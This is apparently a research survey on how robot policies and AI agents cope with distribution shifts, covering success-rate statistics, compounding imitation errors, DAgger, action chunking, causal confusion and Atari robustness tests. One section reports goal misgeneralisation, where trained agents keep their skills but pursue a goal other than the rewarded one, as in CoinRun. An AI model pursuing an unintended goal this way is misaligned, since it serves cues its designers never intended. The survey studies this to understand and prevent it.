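# How robots and AI agents cope with unexpected changes in their surroundings: narrowly trained policies and foundation-model agents compared

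## What can change, and how robustness is measured

Many robots and software agents now run on neural networks that are trained in one set of conditions and used in others. Their performance often falls when something differs, such as when a camera has moved, an object stands elsewhere or a tool has stopped working. *Algorithmic Robustness* (Jensen, LaMacchia and colleagues, 2023) analyses robustness in terms of a system, the task it performs and the environment it works in. A system is robust to the degree that its performance holds up when the task or environment changes. The paper treats robustness as relative because some changes, such as fog for a driver, make a task harder for any system, however good.

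The running example is a robot that clears the table after a meal. At each moment it receives an observation, which consists of camera images, the positions of its joints and gripper, and an instruction such as "clear the table". It responds with an action, which is a command to its motors. Many current systems issue a short run of future actions at once, called an action chunk. The policy is the rule that maps observations to actions. The notation π(A | o) means the probability that policy π assigns to action chunk A given observation o.

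A rollout is one complete attempt at a task. The number of successful rollouts depends on the definition of success. In *RobotAgentBench* (2026), a collection of test tasks for robots, the table-clearing task is complete only when every designated piece of rubbish is in its correct bin and the robot has let go of it.

Suppose engineers trained the robot on 500 recorded demonstrations, all from one kitchen, in daylight, with a camera bolted above the table. These conditions, and how often each occurred, make up the training distribution. A distribution shift is a difference between that distribution and the conditions the robot meets in use. In *CROP*, Altmann, Ritz and colleagues (2023) give the example of sensors that degrade over time, and point out that a shift may be too slight to notice.

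### Kinds of change

*When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests language-model agents by secretly altering the computers they work on. It sorts the changes into four kinds: changes to what the agent observes, how it can act, what it may do, and how the environment responds. The goal stays fixed in these tests, but outside them it can change too, which makes a fifth kind. The examples below are invented, except for the read-only folder, which comes from the paper.

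| What changes | Table-clearing robot | Software agent |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent observes | The camera has slipped on its mount | A log file uses a new date format |
| How its actions work | A worn gripper closes only halfway | A command takes different options |
| What is permitted | One cupboard is now off limits | A folder has become read-only |
| How the world responds | The plates are wet and slide | A server drops every third request |
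| What the goal is | "Leave the glasses" | The user wants a summary, not a full report |

A robot is usually told when its goal changes, but nobody tells it when its gripper is worn. In the system described in *Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025), a person can interrupt the robot as it clears a table by saying "that's not trash" or "leave it alone", and the robot has to work out which object the person means.

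Displaced objects do not fit neatly into the scheme. Moving a mug 20 centimetres to the left changes the image, but also the physical scene and the reach the robot has to make. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) puts such cases in a separate class, variation in the starting state, alongside variation in observations, in the dynamics of the world and in the reward.

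A change may be present when the robot starts, or it may occur partway through the task. *LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) explains why these are different tests. After a mid-task change, the robot has to continue from a position it reached under the old conditions, and it may still be executing queued actions that the policy chose before the change. But it may also have finished the hard part already, so a mid-task change is not always harder to handle. When the researchers shifted the camera in simulated tasks, one policy succeeded 12.4% of the time if the shift came mid-task and 1.3% if the new view was there from the start, compared with 68.2% with no shift.

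### Invariance and adaptation

Some changes in a robot's surroundings call for invariance, which means the robot should keep doing exactly what it did before. A new tablecloth is one example, because the same behaviour still works. Other changes call for adaptation, which means the robot has to change its behaviour. If a dishwasher door is jammed, repeating the usual motion achieves nothing, so the robot has to notice that the door will not open and do something else, such as stacking the plates beside the sink.

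Jensen and colleagues write that designers usually prefer invariance, other things being equal, because an invariant system loses no time adjusting. Systems that do adjust can cope with a wider range of changes. Jensen and colleagues divide these into responsive systems, which react suitably but carry nothing over to the next task, and adaptive systems, which learn from the experience. Both count as adaptation in the broad sense used here. Invariance can also be a fault, depending on what one measures. For example, a car that drives the same way on every road surface keeps its delivery times on icy roads but becomes less safe.

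*A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to tell which ability a change calls for. It classes a change as visual if it alters the images, semantic if it alters the instruction, and behavioural if it alters what an expert would do. Invariance can be enough only when a change is not behavioural. A change can have more than one label. In the base task, "put carrot on plate", rewording the instruction as "put the orange object on the plate" is purely semantic, because the right movement stays the same. Moving the object is both visual and behavioural, while changing its weight is behavioural but not visual.

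The displaced mug falls between the two abilities. A policy trained with mugs in many positions will reach for the new spot using the same rule as always, and it need not detect that anything is unusual. Adaptation in the more demanding sense starts when the rule's usual output fails and the agent must infer from the failure what is different. This does not require retraining. Kirk and colleagues note that a policy which takes its own history of observations and actions as input can change its behaviour within a single attempt. A policy that receives only the current image lacks this history, so its input may be the same after a third failed grasp as after the first.

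### Narrow and broad training

Until recently, robot learning meant training a separate policy for each robot, task and environment (Kadam and Parsa, *Vision-Language-Action Models*, 2026). A policy can thus be narrow in the tasks it was trained on, the conditions it was trained in, or both. A robot trained only to clear tables, but in ten thousand simulated kitchens, is narrow only in task, while one trained to wipe, fold and stack in a single laboratory is narrow only in conditions. Altmann and colleagues trained some of their agents narrowly in both respects, on one task in a single grid layout, and tested them in an altered layout. Below, "narrowly trained" describes a policy trained from scratch on one task or on a small range of conditions. Narrow and broad systems that are compared often differ in both tasks and conditions, which makes the source of any advantage hard to identify.

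Foundation models are the broad alternative to narrowly trained policies. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), which introduced the term, defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data that developers can adapt to a wide range of tasks, for instance by fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, more specific dataset). In *Foundation Models in Robotics*, Psiris, Argyriou and colleagues (2026) credit these models with driving a shift from single-task systems towards general-purpose agents.

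A foundation model can drive an agent as a planner or as a direct controller. A planner uses the instruction and its view of the scene to issue steps such as "pick up the cup", which a separate controller carries out. A direct controller produces the movements itself. Most direct controllers are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements and are usually built on a model already trained on images and text. Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Show-Harness* that retraining a model to produce motor signals tends to make its general knowledge less accessible by tying it to one robot body, whereas a planner keeps that knowledge but has no direct control over how the controller carries out its steps.

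*Hi Robot* combines a planning model with a VLA. The planning model picks the next short command every second, or immediately if the user speaks, and the VLA converts the command into motion. Software agents built on language models do not need this conversion because their actions are commands, code and tool calls, which are already text.

Broad training could plausibly improve both invariance and adaptation, though an agent could easily have one ability without the other. If a model is trained on images from millions of homes, its training data includes many different tablecloths, which should help with invariance. If it is trained on text, the data includes descriptions of what people do when a dishwasher jams, which should help with adaptation. But a model's knowledge does not automatically affect how a robot moves. According to Kadam and Parsa, most VLAs observe only the current moment,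 which makes it harder to detect that something has gone wrong.

### Success rates and drops

The basic measure is the success rate, the share of rollouts that meet the success criterion, but it is crude. In a post on its RoboLab test platform, NVIDIA describes a policy that was told to put all the plastic bottles in the bin, put an orange in too, and still technically passed. Some tests therefore give partial credit. *π0* (2024), the paper on an early VLA of the same name, scores a table-clearing task by awarding one point for each correctly sorted object, out of 7 in the easy version and 12 in the hard one. Scores under different rules are not comparable, since a robot that sorts 11 of 12 objects gets 92% under this rule but zero under one that requires a fully cleared table.

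Researchers measure robustness by comparing success rates before and after a change. The absolute drop is the original rate minus the new rate, in percentage points, and the relative drop is the absolute drop divided by the original rate. Singh and colleagues call the absolute drop the "adaptation gap" when the instruction and the success criterion stay the same and the changed task is still solvable.

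Either drop can mislead on its own. The first two rows of this table are invented, and the other two come from Zhang and colleagues, who measured two VLAs in simulation with and without a mid-task change.

| Policy | Before | After | Absolute drop | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (invented) | 95% | 70% | 25 points | 26% |
| B (invented) | 60% | 55% | 5 points | 8% |
| MolmoAct2 | 80.3% | 66.9% | 13 points | 17% |
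| SmolVLA | 26.1% | 15.0% | 11 points | 42% |

Policy B has the smaller drop on either measure, but policy A is still more useful because it clears more tables both before and after the change. SmolVLA had the smallest absolute drop of the fourteen policies in the study, largely because it solved few cases before the change. It failed after the change in 56.1% of the cases it had previously solved, compared with 20.8% for MolmoAct2. These shares exceed the relative drops because a few rollouts succeeded only after the change, which offset some of the losses. Kirk and colleagues note that a policy that acts at random is likely to have no gap between training and test performance. They recommend judging policies first by their performance in the test conditions. The gap can then help separate policies that perform about equally well, or guide users who care most that a policy will behave in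 use as it did in training.

An agent may also succeed after a change without adapting, because its old behaviour still works. To rule this out, Singh and colleagues keep only changes under which the original solution fails and a revised one succeeds.

### Sampling error

A success rate is an estimate from a limited number of attempts, or rollouts. For a true rate p and n independent rollouts, the standard error is √(p(1−p)/n). With a 90% rate and 70 rollouts, the standard error is 3.6 percentage points, and doubling it gives a rough margin of 7 points either way. For the same case, NVIDIA reports an exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% interval of 80.5% to 95.9%. With 1,030 rollouts, the interval narrows to a range of 88.0% to 91.8%.

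Real robots are slow, so many studies use far fewer attempts. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) gives an interval of 60% to 98% for nine successes in ten attempts, using a related method called the Wilson interval. The simple formula fails when the success rate is near 0% or 100%. If a robot succeeds in all 20 of 20 attempts, the formula gives a margin of error of zero, whereas *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the proper lower bound as 83.2%.

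Comparisons between success rates are even less certain, because both rates have error. If a policy succeeds in 90% of 70 rollouts before a change and in 80% of another 70 after it, the measured drop is 10 points with a margin of error of about 12, so the policy's true success rate may not have dropped. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) gives the example of two policies, one that succeeded in 15 of 18 attempts (83%) and another that succeeded in 11 of 17 (65%). If all success rates are assumed to be equally likely beforehand, the probability that the first policy is better is about 89%, well below what researchers normally require.

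Zhang and colleagues reduce the effect of chance by running each case twice from the same starting state, with identical actions up to the moment of the change, so that a lucky or unlucky start affects both runs alike. Reducing the remaining chance variation requires many independent trials, but trials on a real robot are often not independent. *Physical AI* warns that a shared set-up, the same operator or one long continuous session can correlate them, in which case 70 rollouts carry less information than the formula assumes. The survey also cites an audit of results on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for testing robot policies, which found that many of the improvements were not statistically significant.

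## How small errors grow in policies trained by imitation

Behaviour cloning trains a policy to reproduce recorded demonstrations. For the table-clearing robot, a person guides the arm through the task 500 times while a computer logs what the robot observed and did at every step. Training treats each pair of observation o and action a as a separate example. It adjusts the network to make the recorded actions as probable as possible by minimising the log loss, the sum of −log π(a | o) over all pairs. A recorded action adds about 0.1 to the loss if the network gives it a probability of 0.9, and 4.6 if the network gives it 0.01. The robot does not have to move during training, and nobody has to define a reward.

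A robot trained by imitation learns in much the same way as an image classifier, but unlike a classifier's, its mistakes affect which images it sees next. If the gripper drifts a centimetre to the left of the demonstrated path, the next image may resemble nothing in the 500 demonstrations. The next action is then more likely to be wrong, and it may take the gripper further from the path. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that, because of this feedback, the total error can grow with the square of the task's length.

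### From one slip to a failed task

Suppose a task has T steps, and at each step on the demonstrated path the policy picks a wrong action with probability ε. If the policy never recovers, every step from the first error onwards is bad. The probability that it has made an error by step t is at most tε, so the expected number of bad steps is at most ε(1 + 2 + … + T) = εT(T+1)/2, which is on the order of εT². If something corrects each error immediately, each error causes only one bad step, and the expected total is at most εT.

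*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) gives the more exact version of this argument. The first error comes at step t with probability ε(1−ε)^(t−1) and spoils the remaining T−t+1 steps. Multiplying these two quantities and summing over all t gives the expected number of spoiled steps, T − (1−ε)(1−(1−ε)^T)/ε, which is used for the third column below.

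| Error rate per step (ε) | Steps (T) | Bad steps if the policy never recovers | Bad steps if each slip is corrected at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 37 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 100 | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.001 | 200 | 18.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.001 | 400 | 70.5 | 0.4 |

The policy in the first row is right 99% of the time on the demonstrated path, yet about 63% of its rollouts contain a slip, and those rollouts lose 59 steps on average. In the other rows, each doubling of the task's length nearly quadruples the number of steps lost if the policy can't recover from a slip, but only doubles it if the policy can.

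Most tasks fall between these extremes. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes them with a number u, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards. A nudged fork may take two or three steps to fix, while a shattered glass may ruin the whole task. The policy's extra cost is then at most uTε. Here, though, ε is the error rate in the states the policy itself reaches, including those it reaches by mistake. Behaviour cloning only trains for a low error rate in the states the demonstrator visited. If no demonstration shows someone straightening a nudged fork, the policy may not be able to do it, even though a person could do it easily.

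The quadratic bound describes the worst case, and some problems reach it. Ross and Bagnell's bad example assumes a policy with a given error rate and leaves out how many demonstrations a learner would need to do better. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that behaviour cloning solves this example perfectly after a single demonstration. They then constructed harder problems in which, for any learning method, the loss grows with T² for a given number of demonstrations.

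### A change in the surroundings as an early error

An outside change can put the robot off the demonstrated path before the policy has made any error. Starting the arm in a pose that no demonstration included has the same effect as a slip before the first step. In the example with ε = 0.01 and T = 100, a policy that never recovers then has 100 bad steps instead of an expected 37. A policy that can return to the path in three steps has only three bad steps from the change. A bump halfway through the task has the same effect, but on fewer remaining steps.

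A camera that has slipped on its mount alters every image, so it raises the error rate ε throughout. If ε rises from 0.01 to 0.05, the expected number of bad steps for a policy that cannot recover increases from 37 to 81.

The error bounds assume that the robot starts from the same distribution of states in deployment as in the demonstrations, so a low error rate in training gives no guarantee if that distribution changes.

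### Collecting corrections with DAgger

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy: gather examples in the states the learner actually reaches. Their algorithm, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), starts with ordinary behaviour cloning. The trained policy then controls the system while an expert labels each state it visits with the action the expert would have taken. DAgger adds these labels to all the earlier data, retrains the policy and repeats the process. In the proof, the number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to uT, and the best resulting policy has an extra cost of about uTε plus a constant, where ε is the average error of the best single policy on all the states collected. The proof also assumes a strongly convex loss, which simple linear controllers can satisfy but deep networks generally do not.

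One test of DAgger used Super Tux Kart, a racing game in which the track floats in space and the kart can fall off. Behaviour cloning did not improve with more laps of human driving, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained few recoveries from mistakes. After 15 rounds of DAgger, each adding one lap of about 1,000 labelled images, the kart no longer fell off. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped well before reaching them, so the demonstrations contained no examples of getting free.

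These experiments were easy to run because the game put a fallen kart back on the track, and the Mario expert was a planning program that could label any number of states. On a real robot, a person has to supply the labels, often by judging what they would have done while the learned policy was moving the arm. The early rounds also put a poor policy in control of real hardware, and someone has to clear up after each failure. DAgger can let the expert take control part of the time, which reduces the damage but uses more of the expert's time. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) note in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that access to an expert during training is costly or infeasible in many applications, and that plain behaviour cloning remains the most widely used way to learn from recorded demonstrations.

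An easier way to collect examples of recovery is to disturb the robot while the expert is controlling it. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) analyses a procedure that adds random noise to the commands the robot executes but records the action the expert intended. The noise pushes the robot off the path, and the expert's next actions show how to return. The procedure takes a single round of data collection, though some demonstrations must be noise-free. The paper's guarantee requires smooth dynamics and an expert who can recover from small disturbances. On a simulated running robot, the method performed about as well as more elaborate methods that consult the expert repeatedly.

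### When longer tasks need not cost more

Foster and colleagues showed that behaviour cloning with the log loss can keep the learner's shortfall relative to the expert from growing with task length. If the learner chooses among |Π| candidate policies using n demonstrations, then with probability 1−δ its expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most 8R·log(2|Π|/δ)/n, where R is the largest total reward available in one rollout. The number of steps does not appear in this bound. If the only reward is 1 for a cleared table, a task of 1,000 steps has the same bound as one of 100, provided that it does not need a larger set of candidate policies.

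The older analysis starts from an average error rate per step, and those errors may be spread over many rollouts, each of which a single slip could ruin. Foster and colleagues instead bound the probability that a rollout departs from the expert at all. With enough demonstrations this probability is low, and it does not rise with T. If slips are spread evenly over a task, the error rate per step must therefore fall roughly as 1/T. Substituting this rate into εT² gives growth in proportion to T. The newer bound gives the same growth when every step carries its own reward, because R then equals T. The two results are consistent because the older one holds the error rate fixed as T grows, while the newer one holds the number of demonstrations fixed.

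The newer result needs several assumptions:

- The set of candidate policies includes the expert's own.
- The policy uses the same network at every step. If it had to learn a separate rule for each step, log |Π| would grow with T and the dependence on length would return. This is the kind of problem that Rajaraman and colleagues used for their lower bound.
- The expert always does the same thing in the same situation. With an expert whose choices vary, the error generally shrinks with 1/√n, which is slower than 1/n.

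Under these assumptions, no method that queries the expert, including DAgger, can do better in every case. This limit need not contradict the racing results, because the kart's controller was a linear function of a 25-by-19-pixel image and very probably could not represent the human's driving. When the expert's policy lies outside the candidate set, the resulting error can again grow with T.

To meet the condition in their experiments, Foster and colleagues gave the imitator the same network design as the expert. The loss did not grow noticeably with task length in a simulated walking task or an Atari game. It did grow when the task was to close brackets in the right order, where longer sequences call for a more complex expert.

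Human demonstrators are unlikely to meet this condition so closely. For *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) trained policies on human demonstrations of 90 simulated tasks. They found that an observation from ten steps earlier predicted the person's action better than the current one did. People probably react with a delay and finish movements they have begun. A policy that receives only the current image cannot fully reproduce this behavior.

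### Continuous actions and exponential growth

Robot actions raise a further problem because they are usually continuous. A chess program can choose exactly the expert's move, but a network that outputs a joint angle will nearly always be off by a small amount. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) illustrates this with a simple learning problem in which the average error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, yet the probability of an exact match stays at zero. If any mismatch counts as an error, ε is 1 and the bound of εT² is useless, because no rollout can have more than T bad steps. Rounding the actions to a fixed set of values makes exact matches possible, but the rounding errors can then build up.

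With continuous actions, the outcome depends on whether small deviations shrink or grow. Control theorists call a system stable, in the strong sense used here, if the gap between any two runs satisfies

‖x_t − x′_t‖ ≤ Cρ^(t−1)‖x_1 − x′_1‖ + C Σ ρ^(t−1−k)‖u_k − u′_k‖, with C ≥ 1 and 0 < ρ < 1.

Here x is the state, u is the action, and the sum runs over all earlier steps k. The effect of a difference in the starting state or in an action fades over time. With C = 1 and ρ = 0.9, a starting pose that is 5 cm off leaves a gap of at most 0.6 cm after 20 steps of identical commands. If deviations instead grew by 5% per step, the gap would be 13 cm.

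Simchowitz and colleagues proved that a robot can be stable both on its own and under the expert's control, yet unstable under the learned policy. They constructed a family of problems in which the training error is small, but the error in use is at least the training error times a constant times 1.05^T, up to a ceiling. For T = 100, 1.05^T is about 130, and for T = 200 it is about 17,000. The proof uses pairs of systems that the learner cannot distinguish using the demonstrations. Each expert's policy stabilises its own system but destabilises the other, so any policy the learner adopts can be the wrong one. In a simulation of such a system, sending no commands eventually gave smaller errors than any of the learned policies.

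The theorem applies to policies that are smooth, depend only on the current state and have the same amount of randomness in every state. It assumes that the learner does not know the dynamics and cannot practise. If the system may be unstable, every method that learns only from expert demonstrations fails on some problems. Simchowitz and colleagues also proved that plain behaviour cloning works when the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's path.

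The exponential result does not contradict the finding of Foster and colleagues, whose guarantee depends on matching the expert's behaviour exactly in most rollouts. Their simulated walker had continuous actions and showed no such growth, but the exponential result shows only that errors can grow this way in some continuous tasks, not necessarily in all of them.

### Action chunking as a partial cure

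One way around the theorem is to execute actions in chunks. Most actions in a chunk depend on an observation from a few steps earlier, so the policy no longer responds only to the current state. Zhang and colleagues proved that if the robot is stable without feedback, sufficiently long chunks limit the error in use to a constant multiple of the training error, however long the task. While a chunk is running, the policy cannot overreact to its own deviations, and the stable dynamics shrink them. The required chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the system's constants. The guarantee requires the robot to execute the chunk before replanning, so it does not cover a robot that predicts eight actions and replans after the first.

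Robot arms often come close to the required stability because a fast low-level controller pulls them towards each commanded position. In a simulated tool-hanging task, executing slightly longer chunks of actions raised the success rate considerably. This reasoning does not apply to a robot balancing on two legs, which falls over without feedback.

Two later studies complicate this account. Lazzati and colleagues found that on their 90 tasks, a policy that computed a new action at every step, but from an old observation, did at least as well as chunking, so committing to a sequence of actions was not essential there. Such a policy is also slow to react to its own errors, so the result is compatible with the idea that quick reactions cause the harm. In other settings, a fixed delay was not enough to match chunking, but a randomly chosen delay matched it in every case. Lazzati and colleagues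 attribute this to an effect like averaging many models, because a chunked policy learns to predict each action from observations of many different ages.

*Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (Goyal, 2026) tested the premise directly by adding small errors to a robot's actions in twelve simulated tasks. Most measurements were too small or too uncertain to classify. Among the rest, errors grew more often than they shrank while the robot carried out a fixed sequence of actions. Letting the policy replan at every step rarely turned growth into clear shrinkage. Errors tended to grow most in the first few steps, so short measurements can exaggerate the long-run effect. The results do not refute the theorem, but they suggest that its main assumption is often not clearly met and that policies trained on ordinary demonstrations do not reliably learn to correct themselves.

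Chunking also delays the robot's reaction to outside events. If a plate starts to slide after the second action of a 20-action chunk, the policy cannot respond until it has finished the other 18.

### The same loss in robot foundation models

Robot foundation models also learn mostly by imitation. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), by a team at the Toyota Research Institute, describes vision-language-action models as trained largely this way. According to Lazzati and colleagues, nearly every large robot-policy project since 2023 has also used action chunks. More varied data can lower the error rate per step and may happen to include more recoveries, but it does not remove the mechanism by which one error leads to others. Ten thousand successful demonstrations of other tasks may not show what to do when the gripper is two centimetres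 to one side of a particular mug.

In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe fine-tuning on demonstrations as vulnerable to compounding errors for this reason. They found that one fine-tuned VLA succeeded much less often when the arm started outside its trained range of poses. They then trained two VLAs in simulation with reinforcement learning, so that the models encountered the results of their own actions. Average success on four real tabletop tasks was 64% for one model and 66% for the other, compared with 40% and 46% after training on real and simulated demonstrations alone. The reinforcement learning also rewarded task success directly, so the gain cannot be attributed entirely to better recovery from errors.

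## Policies that succeed in training by relying on the wrong cue

A policy can fail because it learned a different rule from the one its designers intended. Suppose the bin stood at the left end of the table in all 500 table-clearing demonstrations. "Carry rubbish to the bin" and "carry rubbish to the left end of the table" then produce the same recorded actions. If both rules give every recorded action the same probability, they have the same log loss, so the demonstrations provide no basis for choosing between them. The rules lead to different actions only when someone moves the bin.

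The left end of the table is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right action in training but does not make it right. Whether the network learns to rely on the bin or on the left end of the table depends on factors such as which feature is easier to extract from an image. More demonstrations with the bin in the same place would not help, and testing the policy there would not reveal which rule it learned, because both rules produce the right action.

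### Causal confusion in imitation

In imitation learning, this problem is called causal confusion, after *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019). The paper opens with a hypothetical car whose camera sees both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. In an invented recording of 1,000 frames, with five stops of 20 frames each and a light that lags the brake by one frame, the rule "brake if the light is on" matches the driver in 990 frames. It is wrong only in the first frame of each stop and the first frame after it. A car that follows this rule on the road never brakes, because the light stays off until the car brakes. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) treats the hazard on the road as a hidden common cause of the expert's braking and the light.

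De Haan and colleagues tested the idea on two simple control tasks and three Atari games. They trained identical networks on the same demonstrations, but gave some of them the previous action as an extra input, shown in the games as a small symbol on the screen. These networks either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others or never did. In Pong, they predicted the expert's actions better on demonstrations held back from training, but scored lower when they played.

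Wang and colleagues found similar results for driving in a near-photorealistic simulator. Policies given the car's recent path as well as the current view predicted held-out expert actions better than policies without the path, but they drove about half as far and averaged 2.9 interventions, compared with 1.3. Results varied widely around these averages, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

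A policy needs a record of recent events to adapt, but that record also reveals the policy's own recent actions, which in smooth driving predict the expert's next action very well. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) addresses one consequence, the inertia problem, in which a stopped car may fail to set off again because stationary cars in the training recordings usually stay stationary in the next frame.

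An experiment can separate the causes of an action from things that merely accompany it, which recordings alone generally cannot do. For example, someone could switch the brake light on by hand and see whether the driver brakes. De Haan and colleagues propose a remedy based on this principle. They trained one network to act with any subset of its inputs hidden, then searched for the best subset. To compare subsets, they either ran the policy and recorded its total reward, or asked the expert about situations where the subsets led to different actions.

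On a simulated hopping robot and a task of driving a car up a hill, a few tens of trial runs recovered most of the lost performance. The method assumes that the inputs separate into distinct factors, but camera images do not, so for the Atari games the researchers first had to train another network to extract them. They also proved, under mild assumptions, that predicting the expert's action after such interventions requires the correct causal model. A later theorem extends this link to agents in general.

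### Goal misgeneralisation in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can have this ambiguity too. The designer defines success by choosing the reward, but the reward can distinguish two rules only if they earn different amounts of it in the training environments.

CoinRun is a simple platform game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The character starts at the far left of each level and is rewarded only for getting the coin at the far right. For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on generated levels like these, then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided obstacles and enemies but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

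Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent keeps its skills but its behaviour serves a different goal from the rewarded one. They distinguish it from a capability failure, in which the agent gets stuck or stops doing anything sensible. To make the distinction precise, they compare p_agt(τ), the average probability of the agent's path τ among agents that each pursue some goal, with p_dev(τ), its average probability among fixed rules not optimised for any goal. They define goal misgeneralisation as a case where the reward is low and p_agt(τ) is larger than p_dev(τ).

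In a small grid world, one policy took an efficient route to where the goal used to be. The −log p was 14.1 under the goal-seeking explanation and 30 under the alternative. Lower values mean higher probability, so goal-seeking is far more probable. For a policy that got stuck when the researchers moved its starting point, the values were 72 and 69, which favours the alternative. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

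"Goal" here describes behaviour, and the word can make the agent seem more unified than it is. The CoinRun agent had one component that chose actions and another that estimated future reward, and the two had learned different cues, neither of which was the coin. The reward estimate was high near the end of the level whether or not a coin was visible, and it peaked at the final wall. But when the researchers made that wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got that far.

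An agent trained to reach a yellow line in a maze later had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. The training reward did not specify whether colour or shape mattered, so the result shows how the agent resolved that ambiguity more than it shows a mistake. Another agent, rewarded for opening chests and trained where keys were scarce, kept collecting keys after it had more than enough.

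It is less clear whether the CoinRun agent ignored the coin completely. Langosco and colleagues found that it missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent would if the coin were invisible. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of the changed levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%, and suggests that this small difference may come only from better avoidance of monsters and lava.

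The shortcut was also easy to prevent once the researchers knew about it. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), varying the coin's position within the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

### Atari games made easier

A policy may fail after a change because the new conditions are harder. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) tries to rule out this explanation by making tasks easier. For example, an agent that can cross a road full of moving cars should also be able to cross when the cars have stopped.

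HackAtari is a collection of more than 224 variations of over 33 Atari games. The games' source code is proprietary, so HackAtari overwrites values in the emulated console's memory while the game runs. Some variations change only colours, while others alter how the game plays, for example by removing enemies or stopping moving platforms.

Pong provides the clearest case of a shortcut. The computer opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so its height is a good guide to the ball's height. Delfosse and colleagues had earlier shown that agents rely on the opponent's position to return the ball. Standard maps of which pixels influence an agent did not reveal this, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles. HackAtari's "lazy enemy" variation removes the cue without changing the agent's task, by keeping the opponent's paddle still whenever the ball is travelling towards the agent.

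Blüml and colleagues tested six standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms on up to 17 games and 32 variations. DQN, MDQN, i-DQN and C51 learn the value of each possible action, while PPO and IMPALA train a policy directly. The agents had trained on 200 million frames of the original games and received no further training. Each played 30 episodes of every version. The table gives typical scores before and after some of the changes, along with human novices' scores for comparison.

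| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | Novices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: lazy enemy | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Freeway: cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Kangaroo: no enemies or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turned red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Space Invaders: shields moved 3 pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
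| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |
| Star Gunner: no mountains | 59,269 → 50,838 | 29,288 → 15,781 | 166,881 → 171,169 | 2,436 → 2,937 |

To compare games with different scoring, the researchers calculate the percentage change in each agent's margin over random play. A value of −100% means that the agent has fallen to the level of random play. On this measure, the published scores imply that DQN lost more than half its performance in 14 of the 15 games used in the human study. PPO and i-DQN did so in 13, MDQN in 12 and IMPALA in 10. C51 did so in 8 of the 10 games for which an agent was available. Bowling inflates the counts for DQN, PPO and IMPALA, which scored more points there after the change but improved by less than random play did.

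#### The human comparison

The human study had 128 usable participants, although the results section gives 134. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original version for 15 minutes and one variation for another 15. Average scores rose in 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the variation added police cars that constantly chased the player. They fell clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, but its new maze is different without being obviously simpler, so it is a weaker test than stopping the cars in Freeway.

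The comparison favours the humans in several ways. They could learn during their 15 minutes with the variation, whereas the agents' networks were fixed. Everyone played the variation last, so some of the improvement may come from practice. The paper's sample instruction page also tells the player that all the cars have stopped, information the agents did not get.

The percentages also do not show the large differences in skill. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, the novices' performance rose by 55% on the researchers' measure and DQN's fell by 86%. But the novices still lost by 12 points on average, and DQN had fallen from near-perfect play to slightly below their level. The study supports the claim that most of the changes do not make the games harder for people, but it does not show that people played the changed games well.

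#### Agents that lost less

IMPALA still scored higher than professional players on average across the variations, despite large losses in many games. This average is an interquartile mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the results. The human scores come from the original games, so they may be too low a standard for variations that are easier. Blüml and colleagues suggest that IMPALA's training method explains its robustness, but IMPALA also used a more complex network, and they did not test the two explanations separately.

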